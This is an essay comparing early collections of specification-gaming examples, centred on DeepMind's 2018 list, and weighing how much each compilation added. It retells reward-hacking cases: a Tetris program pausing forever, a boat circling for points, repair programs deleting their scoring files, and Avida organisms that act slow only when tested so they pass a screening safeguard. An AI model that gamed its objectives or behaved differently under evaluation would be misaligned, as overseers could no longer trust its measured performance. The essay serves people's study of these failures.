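# DeepMind's 2018 list of specification-gaming examples compared with other collections of its time

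## Specification gaming and the collections that recorded it

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective given to an AI system without achieving what the system's designer intended. It happens because a designer has to state the goal as something a computer can measure, and a system that is good at raising the measurement sometimes does so in a way that nobody wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, compare this to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then found that his food did too. They also compare it to a student who copies a classmate's homework and so gets the right answers without learning the material.

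Researchers long passed such cases around as anecdotes. Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, compiled a public table of them and announced it on a personal blog in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018). Krakovna drew on the work of people who had already been collecting such cases, some of them on blogs and forums, so it is hard to say how much the table added.

Many of the recorded cases come from reinforcement learning, which trains a system, called an agent, by trial and error to raise its reward. A rule called the reward function scores what the agent does, and the agent often starts with no other information about the task. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* compares this to learning an unfamiliar board game over thousands of games without being told the rules. Irpan (2018), a Google researcher, pointed out that anything that earns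 reward then counts as good, even when it earns the reward for the wrong reason. In one of Irpan's examples, Popov and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm in 2017 to stack a red block on a blue one. For the lifting stage, the reward function measured the height of the red block's bottom face. The agent earned the reward by tipping the block over, which put the bottom face in the air.

Other cases come from evolutionary algorithms, which search for solutions by copying, varying and selecting candidates over many generations. A fitness function scores the candidates, and those scores determine which ones reproduce. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an experimenter who wants a legged robot to walk steadily. The experimenter might measure how far each controller takes the robot before it falls, and breed from the ones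 that got furthest. But walking is only one way to cover ground. Some of the creatures that Karl Sims evolved in a simulation in 1994 were tall bodies that moved by toppling over.

Some funny failures come from agents getting stuck rather than gaming the specification. Irpan describes a simulated runner that flipped onto its back early in training and learned to shove itself along from there. It had settled into a mediocre habit and never tried anything better, but it had not found a loophole in the reward function. Irpan reserves "reward hacking", the older and broader term for much the same behaviour as specification gaming, for solutions that earn more reward than the designer's intended answer would. By that definition, reward hacking is much less common than agents getting stuck. Anyone who compiles a list has to decide which failures count as gaming.

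### A program that paused Tetris

*The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console, without detailed knowledge of the game it is playing. The paper came out on 1 April 2013 at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference, with a note saying that the work was real. The program searches over button presses and is neither a reinforcement learner nor an evolutionary algorithm. It can still game its specification, because that requires only an objective.

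Murphy used a first program to find the objective rather than writing it by hand. Games tend to keep facts such as the score, the number of lives and the current level at fixed places in the console's 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory. Murphy played each game for a short while and recorded the memory frame by frame. The program then looked for values that generally went up, on the working assumption that winning always consists of some value going up.

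Single bytes are not quite enough to measure progress. In Super Mario Bros. the level after 1-4 is 2-1, so the second number falls when the player advances. Murphy therefore used lexicographic orderings, which compare memory states as a dictionary orders words. Each ordering lists memory locations from most to least important. State A ranks below state B if A has the smaller byte at the first location where the two differ, so (1, 4) ranks below (2, 1). The program builds many such orderings from different slices of the recording and gives each a weight. To calculate the weight, it ranks all the values the ordering took during the recording on a scale from 0 to 1, then subtracts the rank at the start from the rank at the end. An ordering that climbed steadily gets a weight near 1, and one that fell gets 0.

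A second program plays the game in an emulator, so it can save the state, try something and rewind. At each step it tries about 40 button sequences of ten frames each, and follows each with about 40 longer continuations of up to 800 frames, or about 13 seconds of play. It then chooses the ten-frame sequence with the best prospects, counting only the continuations in which the weighted orderings went up.

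On Super Mario Bros. this worked well enough to finish the first level every time. On Tetris the program completed no lines. It dropped pieces as fast as it could, in positions that Murphy judged worse than random, probably because the game awards a few points for each piece that lands and the program counted those points as progress. When the stack had almost reached the top, the program paused the game just before the next piece would have ended it, and left it paused.

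The program also paused Bubble Bobble when it was in trouble, and Murphy's discussion of that game explains why a pause could score well. A paused game probably looks like modest progress, because a few memory values, such as the current position in the music, keep advancing. The same reasoning fits Tetris. If the program let the next piece fall, the game ended within the few seconds it could look ahead, and the values it was tracking presumably stalled or dropped. If it paused, those values held steady and a counter or two rose slightly, which was the best result available. Murphy does not trace this byte by byte for Tetris, but the objectives learned from that game appear to include frame counters that climb smoothly through the whole recording. In Bubble Bobble, the pause lasted about a thousand frames, until the program found a random continuation that killed three monsters, but a full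 Tetris stack left no such continuation to find.

Murphy wanted the program to learn the human player's notion of progress and carry it further, which in Tetris means clearing lines and staying alive. The objective contained neither idea and had no term for losing. The program paused to keep some numbers from going down, and "pausing to avoid losing" is an onlooker's description of that. It could pause only because Murphy had pressed Start to get through the menus while recording, which put that button among the moves the program could copy. Murphy considered banning the button but disliked the idea, since the aim was a method with no special knowledge of any game.

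The Tetris case is doubtful by Irpan's stricter standard, because a program that cleared lines would have raised the score, and with it the objective, far higher than a paused one could. Pausing was the best move only once the program had played itself into a hopeless position. The case still fits the ordinary definition of specification gaming, since at that moment pausing met the literal objective better than any other move, though no Tetris player would call it playing.

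### The collections in order of date

- 16 July 2015: Armstrong (2015), in *Examples of AI’s behaving badly*, posts a short list on the forum LessWrong, with the Tetris case first, and goes on editing it afterwards.
- 21 December 2016: OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) presents a single case, a boat-racing agent that circled for points and never finished the race.
- Start date uncertain, probably before April 2018: Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, appends a list of misspecified objectives to an essay on a different subject.
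- 11 February 2018: AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018) appears, a web page from a research group that studies the future of AI.
- 14 February 2018: Irpan publishes an essay on the difficulties of reinforcement learning, with several reward failures in it.
- March 2018: Lehman and colleagues post their anthology of cases from digital evolution, which a journal publishes in 2020.
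- 2 April 2018: Krakovna announces DeepMind's list, which stays open to submissions from the public.
- 21 April 2020: Krakovna and colleagues publish an explanatory essay through DeepMind, by which time the list has around 60 examples.

Gwern's list is the hardest to date. It is part of an essay about the legend of a neural network that was supposed to detect tanks. The essay was circulating by 31 December 2017, when Mateos (2017), in *Re: Deep Fool*, quoted its summary on a mailing list, but the quotation does not mention the list of examples. Gwern introduces the list by describing the anthology as the only fairly comprehensive collection known, so at least that sentence dates from March 2018 or later. A copy of Krakovna's blog post kept by Longterm Wiki links to Gwern's list, Irpan's essay and the anthology, which suggests that all three were already online when DeepMind's list came out.

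The anthology and the pieces by AI Impacts, Irpan and Krakovna all appeared within about fifty days in early 2018. This timing makes it more likely that any one of the contributors was replaceable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. These were not independent attempts at the same thing, since Krakovna's post came last and built on at least two of the others.

### What it means for a compilation to add something

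The counterfactual contribution of a piece of work is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Reader and citation counts measure only what happened. A list that thousands of people used may still have contributed little if most of them would otherwise have used an equally useful one.

Credit for a compilation can belong to several people, because its four components can come from different sources. One component is the examples themselves. Murphy described the Tetris pause in print, with videos and source code, two years before Armstrong's post, so no compiler can take credit for that example. Compilers do contribute examples when they write down something that existed only in conversation. Irpan did this with three stories heard from other researchers, including one about a simulated robot hand that was supposed to hammer in a nail but threw the hammer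 at it. Irpan acknowledged having only secondhand accounts and no videos.

Someone then has to decide which cases belong and check that each summary matches its original. The Tetris case shows why this takes work. Armstrong summarizes it in one sentence, saying that an algorithm pauses the game so as never to lose, and Gwern uses nearly the same words and adds a reference to the paper. Neither summary is false, but both leave out that the program never completed a line and that its objective had no term for losing.

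A compiler who finds no new cases can still contribute a great deal through framing, which is the name, definition and moral attached to the cases. AI Impacts collected unexpected solutions "whether due to goal misspecification or successful optimization", so its collection includes both welcome and unwelcome surprises. The same cases can also support quite different lessons. Lehman and colleagues treat the surprises as evidence that evolution is creative even inside a computer, whereas Krakovna and colleagues treat them as a warning about how hard it is to state an objective.

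A list's readership is a separate matter from how carefully it was compiled, and a careless list that is widely quoted may have more effect than a careful one that nobody reads. The counterfactual effect of a list depends on whether its readers would have found the same cases, with the same lesson attached, somewhere else.

On each of these counts, work that would otherwise never have existed contributes much more than work that would have come later anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that people use a list 1,000 times a year for eight years. If nobody else would ever have made one, the list accounts for all 8,000 uses. If someone else would have made one a year later that was nine-tenths as useful, the first list accounts for the 1,000 uses in the first year and a tenth of the value of the remaining 7,000, or the equivalent of 1,700 uses.

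The value of collecting a case depends mostly on whether it was already published. A compilation of published cases mainly saves time, since anyone could collect them again. A story that only one researcher remembers can be lost for good. Lehman and colleagues gave this as a reason for their anthology, calling oral tradition "prone to error and outright loss".

After DeepMind's list appeared in April 2018, others had less reason to start a master list of their own. If few rivals appeared after that date, that is only weak evidence that none would have appeared without DeepMind's list. Armstrong wrote a second post about the anthology, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, and then added a note at the top saying that Krakovna was now maintaining a centralized list. Gwern still went on adding cases from 2019 and 2020.

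## Three views of what DeepMind's list was worth

Users of DeepMind's list have described what they got from it, and Krakovna has written about how little work went into it. These remarks could support the view that the list was a valuable contribution in its own right, that it mostly repackaged other people's work, or that its value lay more in its format and readership than in its content. Nobody seems to have published an assessment of how replaceable the list was. Some users praised the list directly, but anyone arguing for either of the other two views has to piece the case together from remarks made for other purposes.

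Most of the remarks come from a review of 2018 posts that members of the forum LessWrong held in the winter of 2019–20. They wrote short reviews and then voted, with 59 people taking part in the vote according to *2018 Review*. Krakovna had cross-posted the list's announcement to the forum, and during the review she added a retrospective, which *Lessons from Victoria Krakovna*, a web page of quotations, dates to 20 December 2019. The reviewers were commenting under her own post, in a community that already worried about AI risk, so some praise was likely whatever the list's merits.

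### Cases that people knew were real

The most specific praise came from a reader who used the list when explaining the basics of AI risk in conversation. Before it existed, this reader had to think of an example on the spot. The example was probably representative, but the reader could not be sure it had ever happened, which often weakened the point. The list gave the reader cases that had definitely happened, with original sources to find if the other person wanted to follow one up.

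This describes a change in what somebody could do, which is better evidence than general approval. It is less clear that the change required DeepMind's list. Gwern's list also gave references and would have been enough for a reader who knew of it, though few people would think to look for AI examples at the end of an essay about tanks.

In shorter comments under Krakovna's announcement, one reader said people often referred to the list and called it a valuable shortcut, a "proof of concept" for things going wrong. Another thought keeping such a record was really valuable, "insofar as it's accurate", and suggested that the list might one day become a wiki page. A third enjoyed the examples enormously but declined to rate the post as important, because it seemed obvious that AI systems would behave this way. An alignment newsletter writer who recommended the list in the month it came out had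 not heard of several of the examples. Some were therefore new even to a specialist, though they may already have been public on a list that the writer had not read.

*Review of A Map that Reflects the Territory* (Gasarch, 2022) covers the book that LessWrong made from the best posts of 2018. Gasarch, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, complained that some of the essays had no examples, but called Krakovna's "excellent" because it stated what the alignment problem is, namely getting AI systems to do what we want for the right reasons. Gasarch's example was a model that detected pneumonia well only because the more serious cases had come from a different X-ray machine. Gasarch was praising the clear explanation, so a much shorter list might have earned the same praise.

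Krakovna also used the list in research to clarify the difference between reward gaming and reward tampering. In reward gaming, the designer has written the wrong reward function. In reward tampering, the problem is how the function is implemented, or that the agent can affect it because it is part of the environment. OpenAI's circling boat was reward gaming, because the score was the wrong reward. Krakovna's example of tampering was an agent that played the Atari game Qbert. Simonite (2018) reported in Wired that researchers at the University of Freiburg set this agent to score as highly as it could, and that it invented a complicated move that triggered a flaw in the game. The platforms blinked and the agent received millions of points.

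Four months after the retrospective, Krakovna and colleagues defined tampering differently. In their 2020 essay, it means changing the objective itself, for example by hijacking the computer that holds the reward signal or by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. They attributed exploited simulator bugs to the designer's mistaken assumptions, and the Qbert case would now seem to belong in that category. Real cases help to test such definitions, since a definition has to sort them sensibly. But other people had already published both the boat and the Qbert agent, so the list was only a convenience for Krakovna here.

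### About ten hours of work

Krakovna's retrospective is also the best evidence that the list mainly repackaged what others had done. The list had 30 examples when it went up in April 2018, and people had since contributed 20 more through the submission form. Krakovna estimated spending around ten hours in total creating and maintaining it. Krakovna credited the "hard work of finding and summarizing the examples" to the people behind the earlier lists and those who used the form, naming Gwern, Lehman, Irpan and Catherine Olsson, a researcher at Google. When a reader praised the list, Krakovna replied that a lot of the credit should go to Gwern.

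The announcement had already acknowledged this. It described a master list of examples taken from existing sources, because the examples were scattered across several lists, and it thanked Gwern, Olsson and Irpan. On this evidence, an example typically reached the table because somebody else had already collected it or sent it in.

According to the retrospective, Krakovna's own work was to put the examples into a common format, clarify or shorten some of the summaries, and decide whether each example was specification gaming or merely a surprising solution. Ten hours for 50 examples is 12 minutes each, including the time spent building the table and handling submissions. That is enough time to tidy a summary and judge the example, but not to read most of the original papers carefully.

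There are reasons not to take this account quite at face value. People tend to be generous with credit when they write in public about a project that drew on their colleagues' work. The 20 later examples also count partly in the list's favour, because an open form attached to a well-known table gave contributors somewhere to send them and a reason to do so. Krakovna's sorting was useful too, because it saved readers who wanted only cases of gaming from having to pick them out of mixed collections such as those of AI Impacts and Irpan.

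The number of hours measures effort, which is a poor guide to value. But the ten hours do show that the table needed no rare skill or large budget, so many other people could have made it.

### One loophole and fifty

Krakovna had not expected the list to catch on as it did. She thought it succeeded because it was fun, standardized, up to date, comprehensive and collaborative. These reasons are the basis for the view that the list's format and readership mattered more than its content.

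People did find the list fun. Krakovna had seen many people post their favourite examples on Twitter, and a writer for Boing Boing called the list "incredibly fun-to-read". One reader was delighted by an entry about an agent that practised inside a learned imitation of a game. The agent found a way to move that kept the monsters from firing a single fireball in some runs, and when a fireball did begin to form, it could make the fireball vanish by moving. The reader compared this to hacking the Matrix. The fun came from the examples, though, and a reader could have had much of it from the earlier lists.

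Krakovna standardized the examples in a spreadsheet with a common format, which Krakovna thought was easier to refer to than the alternatives. It is also easier to copy. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public code repository, consists of the table saved as a data file with a few lines of introduction. Anyone who wanted to do the same with Irpan's essay would first have to separate the examples from the surrounding text.

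The other three reasons depend on one another. Because anyone could submit an example, the list stayed current and grew more complete, and Krakovna thought that contributors came to feel some ownership of it. After one burst of attention, it received new submissions. Readers therefore supplied some of the content, so it is hard to credit the list's success to format alone. A well-designed table that had stayed at 30 examples would probably have lost readers to a longer list.

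The list's length also mattered for persuading people. Krakovna had noticed that people who hear about a single case of specification gaming often answer that the designer can just close the loophole. In the block-stacking case, for example, the designer could try to stop the agent from flipping the red block over by adding a rule that the block's top face must be above its bottom face. Krakovna and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that this would still not be enough, because the bottom face must also line up with the top of the blue block, and that it is easy to miss one of these conditions. But a listener may still feel that a careful person would eventually have found both conditions.

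The next case, the boat, needs a different scoring rule, and the one after it, Qbert, needs a bug fixed in somebody else's game. None of these repairs helps with the others. Krakovna argues that any one loophole can seem obvious in hindsight, but that 50 of them are much less so, and that a listener who has seen all 50 can more easily accept that closing them one by one does not scale. The 2020 essay adds a reason to expect the problem to grow. A very good learning algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error in the objective, where a weaker one would have missed it and ended up closer to what the designer wanted. An objective that has worked so far may therefore fail with a better algorithm.

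The 50 cases have limits as evidence. The list records only failures, so it cannot show how often a designer's objective works as intended. The cases also come from many separate projects, so they show that designers in many situations overlook many different things, but not that a team which kept patching one system would never finish. The argument is strongest against the listener Krakovna had in mind, who thinks the loophole in front of them was an isolated slip, because the variety of failures matters more for that listener than their frequency.

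The argument also depends more on having a long list than on having this particular one. The anthology and Gwern's list each gathered many cases in one place, and either could have made much the same impression. But DeepMind's list had the advantage of leaving out cases that were merely surprising, which a sceptic could have picked out and dismissed.

### Where the views part

Much of the disagreement is about where the entries came from. Simonite reported that Olsson, who contributed to the list, also kept "her own private zoo of AI bugs". The list would deserve more credit for including an example from that collection than for copying one from Gwern. Krakovna's figures do not show how many of the 20 submitted examples their contributors had found in published papers.

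People who value the list because its cases are real also need somebody to have checked them. A link to the original source lets readers check a summary, but it does not mean that anyone has. Even a carefully produced account can contain errors. A reader of the 2020 essay asked why the block-stacking robot had not put the red block upside down on top of the blue one, which would have raised its bottom face even higher. Krakovna replied that the agent received a fixed reward for grasping the block once its bottom face was more than three centimetres up, so it gained nothing by lifting the block higher. Krakovna agreed that the essay made the reward sound proportional to height and promised to correct it, but the version on DeepMind's website still has the original wording.

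Whether the framing was new matters most to those who, like Gasarch, admired the list for stating the problem. Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, replied to safety engineers who had been discussing a database of AI failures, most likely Krakovna's. One of the engineers found the AI systems' solutions ingenious and thought the systems had broken none of their rules, so the gaps were in the rules. Another recalled the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson saying that engineers should judge safety against what people want, since the specification can always be wrong. Readers of the 2020 essay on LessWrong likewise found most of it obvious, and Krakovna answered that it was meant as an accessible introduction for machine-learning researchers, not as a source of new concepts. One of those readers thought it would be excellent for undergraduates new to the problem.

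The value of clearly restating an old idea depends on who reads it. The reviewer who found the examples too obvious to be important got some entertainment from the list. A reinforcement-learning researcher who had never considered the problem could have gained much more, and so could the people to whom LessWrong's members were explaining AI risk. Those who think the list was valuable because of its readership have to show that it reached such people and that the other collections had not.

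The list took ten hours to make, which seems to suggest that almost anyone in the field might have made it. In the retrospective, Krakovna wondered what other easy and useful safety resources nobody had yet made. Easy tasks often go undone for years because no one in particular is responsible for them. Since the list took so little work, it is plausible that somebody else would eventually have merged the existing lists, but the ten hours are little evidence of how soon they would have done it or whether they would have kept the result going.

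## The digital-evolution anthology

Lehman and colleagues trace the idea of writing down digital evolution's best stories to a suggestion that Elizabeth Ostrowski made in a laboratory at Michigan State University, more than ten years before anyone acted on it. So a useful and fairly obvious compilation can go unmade for a long time, although this one needed far more work than Krakovna's table.

### Ninety submissions

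The three organizers, Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and Dusan Misevic, sent a call for anecdotes to the field's mailing lists. They received 90 submissions and picked what they called a "greatest hits" collection. Everyone behind a chosen submission became a co-author, and the published version has 53 authors. The organizers took the idea of offering co-authorship from Tim Taylor, who had tried it on an earlier article. It gave scientists a professional reason to write up stories they might otherwise have told only at conferences.

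Lehman and colleagues count 32 anecdotes, representing the work of over 50 researchers. Simonite's article in Wired gave 27, most likely the figure in the first version of the preprint, which went online on 9 March 2018. Lehman and colleagues kept revising the text and raised the count to 32 while the paper was still a preprint. An early notice, Improbable Research's *Artificial Life Breeds Surprising Duh Moments for Its Programmers* (2018), cites a second version from 29 March.

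"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" describes its collection as fact-checked. It does not mention rerunning experiments or having an outsider review the records, so the checking seems to consist mainly of getting each story from the researchers involved. Their accounts are valuable because whoever ran an experiment knows what the fitness function was and may still have the code or a video. Their former collaborators are often coauthors of the paper and would notice a mistake.

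The Qbert case shows the difference this can make. According to Wired, the agent collected millions of points. The anthology, whose authors include two members of the Freiburg team, puts the score at nearly a million, against a previous record of about 24,000. It also describes two bugs. In the first, which was already known, the agent lured an enemy into jumping off the platform with it. The game awarded points for the kill and did not count the agent's death, so the agent could repeat the trick until time ran out. The blinking platforms came from the second bug, which even the game's original developers had not known about.

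First-hand accounts can still be inaccurate. Some of the stories were more than twenty years old by 2018. In one, from a university class in 1997, a program won games of tic-tac-toe on an infinite board by playing a move so far away that its opponents ran out of memory and crashed. Many of the anecdotes are based on a paper from the time, which helps, but experimenters seldom report in their papers what they had expected to happen.

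The surprise is therefore self-reported. Lehman and colleagues consider experimenters well placed to report it, but ask readers to allow for hindsight bias, which makes an outcome look predictable once somebody has explained it. Contributors may also remember being more surprised than they were, because they were asked for surprising anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying researchers about how often they are surprised, but concede that this would also depend on self-reports.

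A few of the stories are second-hand. Adrian Thompson, for example, evolved an electronic circuit that worked only at the temperature of the laboratory and got worse when Thompson disabled components with no connection to the main circuit. Thompson did not co-write the anthology, which retells the case from the published paper.

### Four categories, two of them about gaming

The anthology groups its anecdotes into four categories. Some headings cover two or three teams' experiences. Counting these separately gives eight stories per category, which matches the stated total of 32. The last column below shows whether each story meets the ordinary definition of specification gaming, though a few of these judgments are debatable.

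| Category | Headings | Separate stories | Specification gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misspecified fitness functions | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Unintended debugging | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Results beyond expectations | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Convergence with biology | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 32 | 14 |

The eight stories about misspecified fitness functions all fit the definition of specification gaming. In each, the fitness function rewarded something other than what the experimenter thought it did. One team evolved a lens system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two and met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was over 20 metres thick. Physicists who wanted low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms got a solution with all the atoms at a single point.

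The category "unintended debugging" covers cases where evolution exploited a fault in the software or hardware. In 1997 Robert Feldt tried to evolve a controller that would brake aircraft landing on a carrier, with better scores for lower forces on the plane and pilot. Controllers with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once. They produced forces too large for the computer to store, so the number rolled over to zero, and the simulator treated this as a perfectly gentle landing.

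Two stories in this category are not really gaming, because both robot arms did the intended task, even though a disabled part should have prevented it. In 1996 David Moriarty and Risto Miikkulainen were evolving controllers for a simulated robot arm, and a bug had disabled its main motor. The arm reached its target anyway by whipping its elbow round so that the whole robot turned. In the other, researchers deliberately disabled a robot's gripper, and the arm learned to hit a box in a way that forced the fingers open around it.

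These two categories overlap. In the preprint, Lehman and colleagues listed the lens and carbon stories among the bugs, but by 2020 they had moved them to the misspecified fitness functions. Either placement is defensible, because an energy model that lets atoms overlap is a faulty simulation of physics and also a faulty fitness function if it supplies the score.

The results that exceeded expectations were legitimate solutions, but establishing that could take some work. Babak Hodjat evolved rules for a multiplexer, a device that selects which of several input signals to pass on, and the solutions seemed to have too few rules to work. The experimenters suspected a bug, as Feldt had, and tested a solution on every possible case, all of which it passed. The solution relied on the order in which the system evaluated its rules, so it needed fewer of them than anyone had thought possible. Somebody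 therefore has to look at how a system got a suspiciously good score to tell whether it gamed its specification.

The last category contains evolved results that resemble something in nature. Tom Ray's Tierra, a 1990 virtual world of self-copying programs, produced parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code instead of carrying their own. Ray had set no target for the programs, so there was no specification to game.

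One story in this category comes close to gaming, however. Programs evolved to solve a problem tend to fill up with useless code, because a random change is then less likely to alter code that matters, and more of the program's offspring work. The useless code doesn't raise a program's score on the fitness function, but it helps the program pass on its existing score more reliably, which slows the improvement the programmer wants.

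By this count, 14 of the 32 stories are specification gaming. Lehman and colleagues think the most common source of surprise in digital evolution is probably a gap between what researchers meant to select for and what they did select for. They are in a good position to judge, but the count cannot confirm their view because the organizers chose notable stories, not a representative sample of the field.

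### Krcah's jumping creatures

Peter Krcah wanted to evolve simulated creatures that jump as high as possible. The fitness function was the greatest height that a creature's centre of gravity reached during the test. This mostly worked, and produced creatures about 15 centimetres tall that jumped about 7 centimetres off the ground. But some runs produced a tall tower that scored well without moving, because its centre of gravity was high from the start.

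Krcah changed the fitness function to measure the greatest height above the ground reached by the block that started closest to it. A motionless tower now scored nothing, because its lowest block never left the ground.

Some creatures then scored nearly ten times better than before. They were extremely tall, with a few large blocks, like a head, on top of a long thin pole. When Krcah watched them, he saw that they were somersaulting rather than jumping. Each creature kicked the foot of its pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot up into the air. The foot was the block that had started lowest, so the creature's score depended largely on the length of its pole.

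Both measures failed because they tracked the height of a single point on the body, which a creature can raise by being tall or by tipping over. In a jump, every part of the body is off the ground at once. Measuring the height of the creature's lowest part at each moment would probably have ruled out both the tower and the somersault, though it might have allowed another way to score well without jumping. The anthology does not record whether Krcah found a measure that worked.

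The case supports Krakovna's point about people who think a designer can simply close the loophole. Krcah closed it with a sensible repair, but the repair opened another. The problem was not evident from the scores, since a tenfold improvement looks like success to anyone who hasn't watched the video.

### A sorting program that returned nothing

The GenProg system repairs faulty computer programs by evolution. A user supplies tests that a correct program should pass. GenProg makes variants of the faulty program, and those that pass more tests have more offspring.

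Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory tried GenProg on a program that sometimes failed to sort numbers correctly. Their tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order, but not whether they were the same numbers as in the input. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had no numbers out of order. A human programmer would hardly need to be told to keep the numbers, and Lehman and colleagues attributed the failure to tests written with human programmers in mind.

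In other experiments, the fitness function scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores, although they were plainly still broken. One of them had deleted the text files when it ran. With the files missing, the scoring code found no difference to penalize and gave perfect scores to that program and all the others.

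The empty list satisfied a badly written test without changing it. The deletion changed what the programs were scored against, which is close to what Krakovna and colleagues called tampering, as distinct from gaming, in 2020. The anthology treats both as the same kind of trick, along with a third case in which researchers limited how much processor time a program could use and GenProg produced programs that slept forever and so used none.

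In all of these cases the researchers eventually got properly repaired programs by changing the fitness function or forbidding certain behaviour. Unlike Krcah's experience, these cases show that patching one loophole after another can work when the task is small and somebody inspects the results. The anthology contains several other successful patches. For example, Karl Sims stopped the toppling creatures by letting them settle before the simulation began to reward movement.

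### Organisms that played dead

The third case comes from Avida, a system in which small programs called digital organisms copy themselves and compete for resources. Organisms that perform certain computing tasks run faster and so replicate faster. Charles Ofria wanted to study how organisms evolve to withstand a high rate of harmful mutations. To isolate that effect, Ofria tried to stop replication from getting faster.

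Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant replicated in a separate test environment. It eliminated any mutant that replicated faster than its parent and returned the rest to the population. Replication rates should never have risen under this rule, but they stayed level for a while and then started to climb.

The cause was that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and some organisms had evolved not to replicate when they received them. These organisms looked slower than their parents, passed the screening, and replicated quickly once they were back in the main population. They didn't need to understand that they were in a test. The screening selected for this behavior by eliminating faster mutants unless they happened to behave differently on the test inputs.

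Ofria then drew the test inputs at random from the same distribution as in the main population. This helped, but replication rates kept improving. The organisms could no longer distinguish the test from the main population, so they now performed the tasks that made them faster only some of the time. An organism that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow during the test. If it passed, it could still benefit from the task afterwards.

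Ofria finally succeeded by no longer relying on a single test. He tracked replication rates along each line of descent and eliminated, in real time, any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors had, so one lucky result was no longer enough for an organism to escape.

"The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution" lists this story under misspecified fitness functions, though Avida's organisms evolve by natural selection and Ofria had not given them a target. His screening rule was the specification that failed. The story still fits the definition of specification gaming well, because the organisms met the rule's literal condition, slowness in the test, and defeated its purpose. Unlike the other two cases, it shows a safeguard being exploited.

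### Biologists, practitioners and AI safety

Lehman and colleagues wanted both to preserve an oral tradition and to persuade biologists, many of whom dismiss digital evolution as "only a simulation". Researchers in the field often respond with anecdotes like these, and the team thought written accounts from the original scientists would make that response more convincing.

That explains why more than half the anthology has nothing to do with specification gaming. In an Avida experiment by Richard Lenski and colleagues, for example, populations evolved a complex logical function, some of them through mutations that at first halved the organism's fitness. The result is more likely to interest biologists, since it has no bearing on badly stated objectives.

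Most of the advice to practitioners first appeared in the 2020 version. Lehman and colleagues tell practitioners to doubt their ability to write a sound fitness function and to expect several rounds of correction. They also recommend examining the set-up as an adversary would and regularly watching what the simulated solutions do. They warn that published papers tend to present the final successful experiment as if it were the only one, which misleads newcomers about how smoothly such work goes. This tendency helps explain why so few of the failures had reached the literature.

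In the 2018 preprint, Lehman and colleagues already connected their first category, then called "selection gone wild", with the AI safety concern that a reward function can look sensible and still have perverse results when a system optimizes it. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others, and Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. They also suggested that digital evolution could help train people to design safer reward functions, since experienced researchers develop better intuitions about what a given incentive will produce, even if they still get comical results in a new simulation.

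The journal version goes further and names the problems as negative side effects, reward hacking and AI alignment. On side effects it cites a 2018 paper by Krakovna and three colleagues. So by the time DeepMind's list appeared, a paper with dozens of authors had already connected such cases to AI safety. But the connection was made in one paragraph near the end of a long article about the creativity of evolution, where somebody looking for material on AI risk could easily have missed it.

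### The limits of a fixed paper

The anthology covers evolutionary algorithms, so it leaves out much of what interested AI safety researchers by 2018, including reinforcement-learning cases such as OpenAI's boat and the block-stacking arm. The Qbert agent qualified only because the Freiburg team had used an evolutionary method on a game that others usually tackle with reinforcement learning. A reader who knew only the anthology might have concluded that specification gaming happened only with evolutionary algorithms. DeepMind's list, which took some of its entries from the anthology, includes both kinds of case.

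The anthology's account of Krcah's creatures runs to a few paragraphs and explains the failed repair, which a one-line summary would probably leave out. But anyone who wanted to use the stories in a talk or an argument had to shorten them first.

The paper could also grow only when its authors revised it. The 2020 version includes a story about useless code that the preprint lacks, but after that the text was final. The organizers had already rejected many submitted stories, and a researcher who found a new case in 2021 could submit it to Krakovna's form but not to the anthology.

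## OpenAI's boat race and the community lists

OpenAI contributed a short blog post about one video game, while the anthology drew on dozens of researchers. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who then worked at OpenAI and are now at the AI company Anthropic, published the post in December 2016.

### Circling the lagoon

The game was CoastRunners, a motorboat race. Most players try to finish the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points only for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI included it in an internal benchmark of racing games for reinforcement learning systems, assuming that a system with a high score would also finish the race.

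The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but still scored 20% more than human players on average.

Amodei and Clark added that the boat scored more by circling than it could have by completing the course normally. Its behavior therefore meets even Irpan's strict standard for reward hacking.

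The post gives no point values, so the numbers below are made up to show how circling can win. Suppose each target is worth 100 points and a race lasts two minutes. A good player hits 40 targets on the way round and finishes with 4,000 points. In the lagoon, the three targets reappear every 7.5 seconds. A boat that stays there for two minutes completes 16 circles, hits 48 targets and scores 4,800 points.

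A bonus for finishing would fix this only if it were large enough, and to set it the designer would have to know about the lagoon and how long a boat could stay in it. With a bonus of 1,000 points, the racing boat scores 5,000 and outscores the circling boat. But if the game lets boats continue for three minutes, the circling boat completes 24 circles and scores 7,200, while the racing boat still has 5,000.

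Amodei and Clark recommended designing reward functions more carefully and relying less on hand-written ones. An agent could learn from human demonstrations, since nearly everyone who plays the game tries to finish the race. People could also rate the agent's attempts or share control with it, and a very small amount of such feedback might have stopped the circling. Or an agent could train on many similar games and infer a common-sense reward function for a new one, which would probably reward finishing the race heavily.

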